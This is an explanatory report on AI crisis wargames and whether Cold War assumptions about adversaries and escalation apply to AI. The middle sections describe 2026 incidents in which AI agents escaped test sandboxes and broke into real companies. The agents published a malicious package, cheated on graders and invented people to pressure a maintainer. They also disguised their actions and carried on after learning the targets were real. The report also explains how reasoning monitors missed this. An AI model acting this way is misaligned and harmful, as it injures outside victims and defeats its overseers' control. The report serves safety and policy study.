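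- **How AI advances:** The online version had one line of progress for language and another for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the two lines have merged.
- **Who can get a model:** Stealing a rival's AI was among the most common moves. It matters less when capable models are free to download, which the designers found difficult to represent. It still matters for models that companies keep to themselves.

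The assumed speed of AI progress has held up better. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to surprise the players, but by 2024 the exaggerated pace had proved more accurate than their own forecasts.

The game's stated purposes are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, from the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place, adds that decision-makers can use the game to test their assumptions. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play so that they would realise some coordination on AI development was necessary. That is a legitimate objective for a teaching game, but the players' agreement afterwards would be poor evidence that such coordination is necessary.

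### Companies in a war: Crisis 2030

MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* describes Crisis 2030, a two-day military crisis game held in 2025, in which one of the four teams played American and European companies. The other three played the American, European and Russian governments. Each team had its own political, commercial and military interests. The 30 participants came from government, industry and academia.

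In *Corporations in the Crosshairs*, Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul (2026) describe a wargame about a renewed confrontation over Ukraine in 2030. The 29 expert players included senior business executives, retired generals and admirals, and former diplomats and intelligence officials. They report that physical and cyber attacks on commercial property can lead to escalation. This is evidence against the argument that such attacks are less provocative than attacks on governments or armed forces, although it comes from a single game.

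They also concluded that business leaders could give governments critical information, put their companies' resources behind government efforts and bring in other firms, but might put profit ahead of the national interest. An exercise in which White supplies the company's answers would reveal this risk only if White had already thought of it.

Crisis 2030 was about companies in wartime generally, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. It also put all the companies on one team, which makes it easier for them to agree. In Intelligence Rising, competing developers have reasons to hide things from each other and from the government. A government that asks two rival developers for help in a real crisis may get different answers, and an exercise with a single private-sector team is unlikely to prepare it for that.

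### A player for the AI

Intelligence Rising uses dice rather than a player to represent an unsafe AI system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a participant play the AI in its tabletop exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes taking that role.

About a dozen people took part in the AI 2027 team's wargame. The roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff and, as a single role, the entire AI safety community. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* also lists China and the head of a leading AI company. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. The team took the pace from its own forecast, *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027.

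Dice rolls at the start of the game determine the AI's values. In Adler's session, the AI was not malicious, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Because Adler played the AI, the other players faced an opponent that could plan and respond to them, which a scripted outbreak cannot do. Adler points out that a person's plans are probably worse than a superintelligent system's would be. A win for the human players may therefore not show that people could beat such a system.

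The exercise cannot test the *AI 2027* forecast either, because the organisers take the rate of progress from it. But players can use it to explore decisions that might follow if the forecast were right. The group wants to put the game online and eventually have millions of people play it, with language models possibly taking the other roles.

Other sponsors can change the threat while keeping the format. *AGI animals wargame* describes how Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and animals, ran the exercise once without changes and then wrote an animal-welfare scenario for it. Participants played animal agriculture companies, alternative-protein companies and animal advocates, as well as governments and AI developers.

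### What AI companies rehearse themselves

Much less is known about AI companies' internal exercises. The main account is an October 2026 report by Axios, which the news site Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). According to Axios, top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, or with someone misusing a model already available.

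The reported planning is largely about politics. Executives expect the public to turn against AI and its leaders. They assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, will quickly try to shut AI down but run into difficulties. Axios reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives do not think regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

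An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed part of this, telling Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and that these "are not treated as inevitable". In that statement, the spokesperson did not say that the exercises cover Congress or public anger. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* repeat the story but rely on Axios, so they are not independent confirmation.

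Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to twelve months. Rehearsing such an incident adds no evidence for that forecast.

| | RAND's exercises for US officials | Company exercises, as reported by Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions matter | The president and senior advisers | Company executives |
| The triggering event | Varies, from a cyberattack to a rival's claim of AGI | Most likely a cyberattack on essential services |
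| What makes matters worse | Usually a new development in the crisis | Public anger, blame and attempts to restrict AI |
| Purpose | Find the plans and tools that the government lacks | Prepare for various circumstances, according to OpenAI; educate Congress and influence legislation, according to Axios |

RAND presents each scenario as both an acute crisis and a sign of where AI may be heading, so its exercises are also about long-term policy. Its Societal Warfare game deals with public anger too. But a government may treat the political reaction, such as a law passed after a disaster, as part of the solution, while the company in the planning that Axios describes has to prepare for that law much as it would for another attack.

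The companies' exercises are still legitimate. A company that has just caused a blackout will have to answer to Congress, and it may give better answers if it has rehearsed. But an exercise about legislation can't replace one about stopping the agents, though *preparedness* could mean either.

### Do sponsors choose convenient threats?

A threat is convenient if it makes the sponsor's preferred response look right. People may understandably suspect AI developers of choosing such threats for their own exercises. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that portraying AI as immensely powerful, or even dangerous, reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money.

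But public fear of AI also hurts the companies that develop it. The same article cites an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26 per cent viewed AI positively, and several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. A company trying only to protect its reputation would probably avoid scenarios in which its own agents escape and cut off the water supply. The reported exercises therefore do not fit the simplest worry, that companies pick only threats that flatter them.

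The companies' interests may have more influence on what happens after the attack. Axios's October report lists reasons why an attempt to stop AI might fail: Congress may lack the expertise, slowing AI investment could hurt the economy, and so many models are free to download that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only defence against rogue AI. These reasons may all be true, but they would also justify letting the companies carry on and buying more of their products.

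One way to test for this would be to replay the exercise with less comfortable assumptions. In one version, Congress would be well informed and shutting down the largest data centres would stop the attack. In another, the company would have noticed the escape two weeks earlier and told nobody. The executives' advice would be more convincing if it stayed the same, as with FMC's replayed merger game. Axios does not report whether any company has tried this.

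Companies may not volunteer for the harder versions. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, says that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory independent audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. Neither point shows what is in OpenAI's exercises, but a company that opposes compulsory audits has little incentive to rehearse a disaster that an audit would have prevented.

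Investors can have a stake as well. *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, puts eight players in leadership roles in American AI companies, politics and defence. Its fictional president has promised to fire every federal worker, and AI companies are the only strong part of a weak economy. This scenario makes private firms look indispensable before play begins, though it may still be useful for exploring how a weakened government bargains with them.

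### Why designers still need the developers

The best argument for involving developers is that outsiders often know too little to write a realistic scenario. Officials may not know how quickly an agent could copy itself, whether its developer could cut off its access, or what records of its actions would survive. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, published research and five RAND tabletop exercises. It concludes that companies developing and deploying AI are closest to where the risks originate, and recommends that leading developers set up separate risk teams and formal routes for reporting problems upwards.

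Company staff also see changes in AI capabilities sooner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the average manager, who uses AI mostly to search for information and improve emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches new models improve all day. Managers like that could easily underestimate what AI can do when writing an exercise. However, the employee also spends evenings and weekends with people similarly absorbed in AI, which could make extreme outcomes seem more likely than they are.

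Developers who supply technical knowledge often have a stake in the conclusions drawn from it. In the Two Moonshots exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, players need the American company's evidence to judge its claim about AGI, but the company is asking for government support and benefits if they believe it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments develop a technically informed view independent of corporate lobbying, and they welcome government AI safety institutes for that reason.

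Until governments have that expertise, a designer can divide the work. Developers could supply technical facts and play their own company, while an independent team chooses the culprit, writes the victory conditions and rules on the results. If the developer's players say they can disable a runaway agent within an hour, that team should ask how they know and whether anyone has tried. The developer could still leave out an awkward fact. Engineers from a second company might spot the omission, though they may have reasons to make a competitor's system sound dangerous.

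The case also needs to allow for more than one developer. Axios mentions an attack on South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. No developer could have reconstructed the whole crime from its own records, and an exercise run inside one company would probably begin with how its own model was used.

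## How far do Cold War assumptions about the adversary carry over?

Cold War games usually gave Blue an identifiable enemy. That choice rested on four assumptions: the adversary is a state, Blue can infer its hostile intent, investigators can trace its attack in time, and governments hold the dangerous technology. In the summer of 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during tests. Nobody had ordered these attacks, so they are a useful check on all four assumptions.

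### AI models that attacked real targets during tests

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The target should be fictional, and the test machines usually have no internet connection.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during such challenges. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company had already described three of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

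- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
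- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep offline and apart from one another. The agents turned an internal software server into a message board, exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

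The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection on in its tests. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The worst came from an agent that proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a configuration error by the testing firm Irregular. Irregular also built all four tests in Anthropic's assessment. The firm says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a human oversight led it to give a fictional target the name of a real website. The incidents are therefore less independent than the number of companies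 suggests.

| Incident | When the activity took place | Who discovered it, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
| Anthropic's three other models | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
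| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI, on 28 July | August |

These cases show that a break-in at a real company can begin with a test that went wrong, without anyone intending to harm the company, so a designer who opens a scenario this way has precedent for it.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The testers had switched off safeguards that the companies' public products have. AISI ended its incident by shutting down the test machines, and Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere. None of the accounts describes physical damage or deaths. A scenario such as Robot Insurgency needs agents that keep running after their developer tries to stop them, and these incidents include no example of that.

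OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last. Both are judgements about how quickly AI will improve, which the incident cannot confirm. Nor does it show that later incidents will also end harmlessly. AISI reports that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

Designers also cannot use the counts to estimate how likely an accident is elsewhere, because the rate depends so heavily on the test. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in twelve, on a hard task with open internet access and, in some runs, a faulty prompt.

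### The adversary is a state

In Cold War games, Blue almost always faced a government, and governments do use AI in attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A designer who casts China as the attacker can cite this case. States can also fund staff and equipment for many years, which few criminal groups can do.

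Criminals need less to mount an attack than they used to. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google's investigators traced it to an attacker who apparently wanted money and who had built the system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams and fraud alongside cyber and influence operations. The test incidents had no adversary in the usual sense.

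It is hard to tell from AI companies' reports of misuse how the threat divides between states and others, because the companies see only misuse of their own services. They would not see an intelligence agency running a downloaded model on its own computers. The published cases may also leave out the most careful attackers, state or non-state.

The Cold War assumption that the adversary is a hostile state carries over in part. It suits a sponsor who wants to study rivalry between states, but it is a poor default for studying AI crises in general, because players would never have to consider the possibility that nobody had sent the attack.

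### Blue can infer hostile intent

Players in a Cold War game knew which government had made a move and had some idea of what it wanted, so they could infer the move's purpose. They could still be badly wrong, as Blue was about North Vietnam, but they were right to assume that someone had made the move for a reason.

Inferring intent might seem easier with an AI system than it was with the Soviet leadership, because developers and researchers have methods that Cold War analysts lacked. A developer can read the model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts. Researchers can also restart the model from a chosen moment, change the evidence in front of it and see whether it acts differently.

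Anthropic used both methods, yet its view of the same events changed within six weeks. In July it reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September it had found that Mythos 5 mostly continued even when researchers edited the record to make a simulation look less likely, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to reasoning biased towards whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

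Later reviews of the AISI incident found that Mythos 5 often continued after researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged the risk of harm (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. A scenario that specifies only "an AI agent" therefore leaves out much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

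The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example of conduct that suggested the wrong motive. The intruder stole credentials and got into private datasets, and Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement. But the intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents trying to pass a test. Many had found the required answer by cheating, and believed that the automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. An outside inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also found that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

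In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In the AISI case, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. It also left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

The Cold War assumption that players can infer an adversary's purpose from an attack does not carry over. Players can make that inference if they know that a person or a government is behind the attack, but they may not know this in the first hours of an AI-enabled crisis. The White cell, which runs the game, can still ask players what they think the attacker wants, as long as it does not automatically treat "to harm us" as the right answer.

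### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that an adversary reasons the way one's own side does. Blue probably made this error in the Sigma games when it trusted bombing to work, because an American official in North Vietnam's place might well have given up. The usual remedy is to bring in specialists on that adversary, as RAND's social scientists did for their Soviet team.

An AI system is harder to specialise in than a Cold War adversary, because developers replace their models so often. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did so about 30 per cent of the time. A Red player who had carefully studied the older model would misjudge its successor.

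An AI system also writes like a person. Because it has learned from human writing and gives its reasons in fluent English, readers may assume that it has the rest of a human mind too, and so that it means what it writes or would stop if it knew it was hurting a stranger. Anthropic's July account contains a mistake of this kind.

Automated monitors can fail in a similar way. Anthropic tested AI monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

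When a person plays the AI, as Adler did in the AI 2027 team's wargame, some mirror-imaging is unavoidable. Imagining the AI as a cold machine bent on conquest still gives it a human ambition. A designer could reduce the mirror-imaging by giving the player a task and a scoring rule instead of an ambition. For example, a player told to get a pass from an automated grader by any available route might think of breaking into an unconnected company to learn how the grader works, which probably wouldn't occur to a player told to act as a hostile AI.

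### Investigators can trace the attack in time

In RAND's European games, a diplomatic note came with each military move, so players always knew who had made it. As early as 1996, Molander and colleagues doubted the assumption that players would know who was responsible for a move.

Incidents in 2026 give some grounds for optimism. AISI stopped its runaway test within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after the break-in began, so the week that investigators need in Robot Insurgency is short but not implausible. Anthropic and Google have also traced deliberate attacks that relied heavily on AI.

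How investigators solved the Hugging Face case is less encouraging. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, but it could not identify the model responsible. OpenAI identified it after a security alert there on 19 July led investigators to the agents.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. It then found break-ins dating back to April, but its first search missed the one from January. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

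The victim's records showed what had happened, and the developer's records identified the attacker. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on rented machines, no developer has such records. A developer that has them may be slow to check them or to admit what it finds.

Nine days is soon enough to work out which customers to warn, but too late for a cabinet that expects another attack tomorrow and has to decide tonight whether to retaliate.

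The assumption holds in part, mainly where a developer keeps good records and comes forward. A wargame can test this if White, the control team, gives the culprit's identity to the team playing the developer and lets that team decide when to tell the government. If White instead announces the culprit on day seven, the players don't learn why identification might be delayed.

### Governments hold the dangerous technology

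Nuclear weapons required rare materials and huge factories, and governments kept control of the finished weapons. Private companies now develop the most capable AI models and sell access to them. But a government may be able to take control when it wants to, as the United States showed in June 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

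The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, the commerce secretary said that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

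Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, and the department can require a licence by letter, without the usual public consultation. Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is much less clear. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also treats the law as hard to apply here.

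These doubts did not delay the shutdown. A wargame can therefore plausibly let Blue shut down a model on the day it decides to, and leave legal disputes for later, provided that an American company runs the model on its own servers. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says the episode helped turn a voluntary system for new models into what is in effect a licensing system.

The government had more power to act than independent knowledge of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Ministers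 in a wargame could easily face the same choice between two companies' accounts.

The order also governed only who could use two models from one company. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during internal tests and was led by a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Chatham House points out that blocking a model just before its release does not slow the development of the next one.

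Downloadable models are even harder to control, because a government cannot recall the copies. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did. Defenders also depend on downloadable models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. If governments managed to suppress such models, victims would lose a tool for analysing attacks.

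The Cold War assumption that governments hold the technology does not carry over to AI, although governments can quickly shut off AI that companies in their jurisdiction run as a service. In a wargame, Blue should have that option, and White should rule that it does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

### Is the Cold War the wrong comparison?

One argument against Cold War analogies in technology policy is that AI, unlike a weapon, is widely used by businesses. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* objects that the US administration increasingly treats AI like a weapon, whereas earlier policy treated it as a general-purpose technology with enormous commercial uses. Keeping a missile design from a rival inconveniences few businesses, but when the United States tried to keep two AI models from foreigners, Americans lost access to them too.

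Chatham House also objects that restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent it from spreading, and that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a common crisis, such as a global financial crash. Both articles are about export controls, but their arguments also apply to a wargame in which Blue's main tools are secrecy and denial. Players in such a game might never discover that they needed a foreign government's help.

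One reply is that the rivalry is real. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND researchers Mitre and Predd observe that great powers are once again in explicit competition. Chatham House accepts that the race between the United States and China makes agreement on safety hard to reach. A scenario in which Beijing and Washington simply cooperate would be at least as unrealistic as one in which they are the only source of danger.

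Cold War planners also thought about accidents and lost weapons. In January 1966, an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, one of which lay in the sea for about eighty days before the US Navy recovered it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. So two hostile governments could prepare for a danger that neither intended. If designers now overlook such dangers, the Cold War games are partly the reason. RAND's mathematicians, for example, left unauthorised launches out of their games, so a designer who copies only the old games will include a hostile adversary but not the precautions that planners took against unintended war.

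The precautions would need some changes for AI. The US Air Force knew at once that it had lost bombs over Spain, but nobody at Anthropic knew for about seven months that a model had broken into other organisations' systems in January 2026. A government cannot notify a rival about an accident it has not heard of, and the developer may be the only one able to tell the government.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that stability between competing powers and people's ability to keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI depend on each other. If so, wargame designers should not always have to choose between a hostile state and a runaway AI as the threat. For example, an American company's AI agents might break into a Chinese bank during a test, in the middle of a dispute over Taiwan. The company's players would know what happened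 and could decide when to tell Washington, while the Chinese players would have only the bank's records. The U.S. government players might have to persuade Beijing that an attack from American computers was an accident before they were sure of this themselves.

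## How far do Cold War assumptions about escalation and deterrence carry over?

Players who know their adversary still have to judge how far a crisis might escalate and what might stop it. Cold War strategists developed a theory of this for nuclear-armed countries, and people who write about AI crises still use its vocabulary. The theory works best when each side can count the other's weapons, escalation follows recognisable steps, leaders have time to think, and threats restrain the other side. AI weakens some of these conditions much more than others.

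### The ladder, the threat and the paradox

In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn published an "escalation ladder" with 44 rungs. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes it as starting with a nonviolent cold war, reaching limited nuclear use at about rung 15 and ending in a mindless nuclear "spasm". A leader could use the ladder to choose a response slightly above the enemy's last move, or stop on a rung to see whether the enemy stopped too.

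Deterrence by threat of punishment means persuading an adversary that it would lose more from an attack than it would gain. In a simple model, the attacker expects to gain G from attacking and to lose L if the defender retaliates, which happens with probability p. The threat deters the attack if p × L is greater than G. Nuclear retaliation makes L so large that even a small p may be enough. But if both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike, retaliating could be suicidal, and the attacker may decide that p is almost zero. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round this, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely to start by accident.

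The stability–instability paradox follows from the same stalemate. If two countries are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, credits the political scientist Glenn Snyder with the first detailed account of the paradox and distinguishes two interpretations. In the "red-line" model, the stalemate limits escalation, so a small war carries a negligible risk of becoming nuclear. In the "brinkmanship" model, that risk is always present, and states exploit it to win concessions.

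White, the control team, has to pick one of these models, perhaps without noticing. If it lets two nuclear powers sink each other's ships for three turns with no chance of a nuclear accident, it has adopted the red-line model. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and illustrates it with two fictional accounts of a war over Taiwan fought with AI-enabled weapons. The stories describe possible routes to nuclear use but don't show how likely it is. Better evidence is scarce, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and most research on the paradox covers only the American–Soviet and Indian–Pakistani rivalries.

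### From the missile gap to the chip count

Cold War governments could count weapons, though not always correctly. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

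American intelligence could correct this mistake because satellites can photograph missile sites, and missiles of a given type are much alike. The nearest equivalent for AI is a count of chips and data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A month earlier, it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. A designer can reasonably give players figures like these as intelligence, because big data centres are hard to hide and a country needs many chips to train the largest models or run millions of AI agents at once.

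However, hardware counts do not capture improvements in algorithms. Suppose Blue has four times as much computing power as Red, and Red finds a training method that needs only a quarter as much computing for the same result. Red can now train an equally capable model in the same time, although no satellite would detect any change. If Blue then learns the method, it regains its lead, again without any change that a satellite would detect.

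A trained AI model is also easier to copy than a missile. A spy who steals a missile design still has to build the missile, but a model is a computer file. A thief who copies it avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run it, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Chip counts are therefore a better measure of how much AI a country can run than of how good its best model is.

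Counting has become less reliable for nuclear forces too. In *Rethinking Armageddon*, Krepinevich and Cohn (2016) describe a "haystack" attack, in which a country with plenty of missiles but few nuclear warheads fires a large salvo containing only a few nuclear missiles, so the defender has to try to stop every missile.

### When players cannot measure the rival's AI

CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, to test what happens when players lack this information. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS used fictional countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or Russia.

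CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group knew how far Purple had integrated AI into its national security system and the other did not. There were three rounds:

1. In the opening crisis, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
2. Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network to attack.
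3. Purple hit Green's early-warning radars, satellites, airfields and ports with conventional weapons. Players chose again.

In the second and third rounds, players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in these ratings, opening strategies or targets between players who knew about Purple's AI and those who did not. But in the third round, the uninformed players chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, arguing for "escalating to de-escalate". The informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

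If this result holds up, a game that measures only how close players come to nuclear war would miss much of AI's effect. Uncertainty about a rival's AI might make players' attacks more violent without changing their estimates of the nuclear risk. Adding AI to a crisis therefore might not bring nuclear war closer, as is sometimes assumed.

The evidence is thin, though. With 29 players, CSIS could easily have missed a moderate difference in perceived nuclear risk. It also reports at least six comparisons between the groups. Even if the groups did not really differ, six independent comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual significance test. The single positive result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

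The experiment did not test whether AI is inherently escalatory, although CSIS treats the results as evidence against that view. Purple had AI in both groups, and the groups differed only in what players knew about it. A better test would add a group whose rival has no AI, as CSIS recommends. Purple's moves were also scripted to escalate whatever Green did, so the players' restraint could not calm the crisis.

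### New rungs, and ways to skip them

Krepinevich and Cohn argued in 2016 that Kahn's escalation ladder badly needed updating. Cyber weapons and precise conventional missiles could now do damage that had once required nuclear weapons, and a crisis might involve several nuclear powers instead of two. A cyberattack that blacks out a capital city has no obvious place on the ladder. One government may consider it milder than an air strike because no bomb fell, while the other may consider it just as serious because people died in its hospitals.

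AI could add new steps to the escalation ladder. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame on AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, much as a Cold War government might have put its bombers on alert. But a rival may be unable to see a change in a software setting the way it can see bombers taking off. Players also suggested that crewed systems might deter an adversary better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking a crewed system means killing people.

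AI could also help a crisis skip rungs on the escalation ladder, which Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official cited by Keating, calls "wormhole escalation." If someone feeds false data to the systems that assess threats, or a faked video convinces a leader that an attack has begun, a government might escalate several steps at once. Its rival would see a huge escalation with no apparent cause.

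Jacquelyn Schneider's games at the Hoover Institution simulate an AI accident during a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between a US aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Schneider's team randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. Schneider's team also randomized whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

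China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the players' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Players were still trying to read an adversary's intentions and respond to them, which is how the escalation ladder is supposed to work. Even so, about 65 per cent of teams that had taken calming steps in the first move chose aggressive actions in the second, compared with 94 per cent of teams that had already been aggressive.

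The accident happened whatever the players decided. In the American version, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice. In a later session, Keating played on the Chinese side and was told that the AI system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Keating's group allowed it to operate only if a human gave the final order to fire, but it still malfunctioned and killed American personnel. The game therefore offers evidence about how leaders might respond to an AI accident, but not about whether human approval would prevent one.

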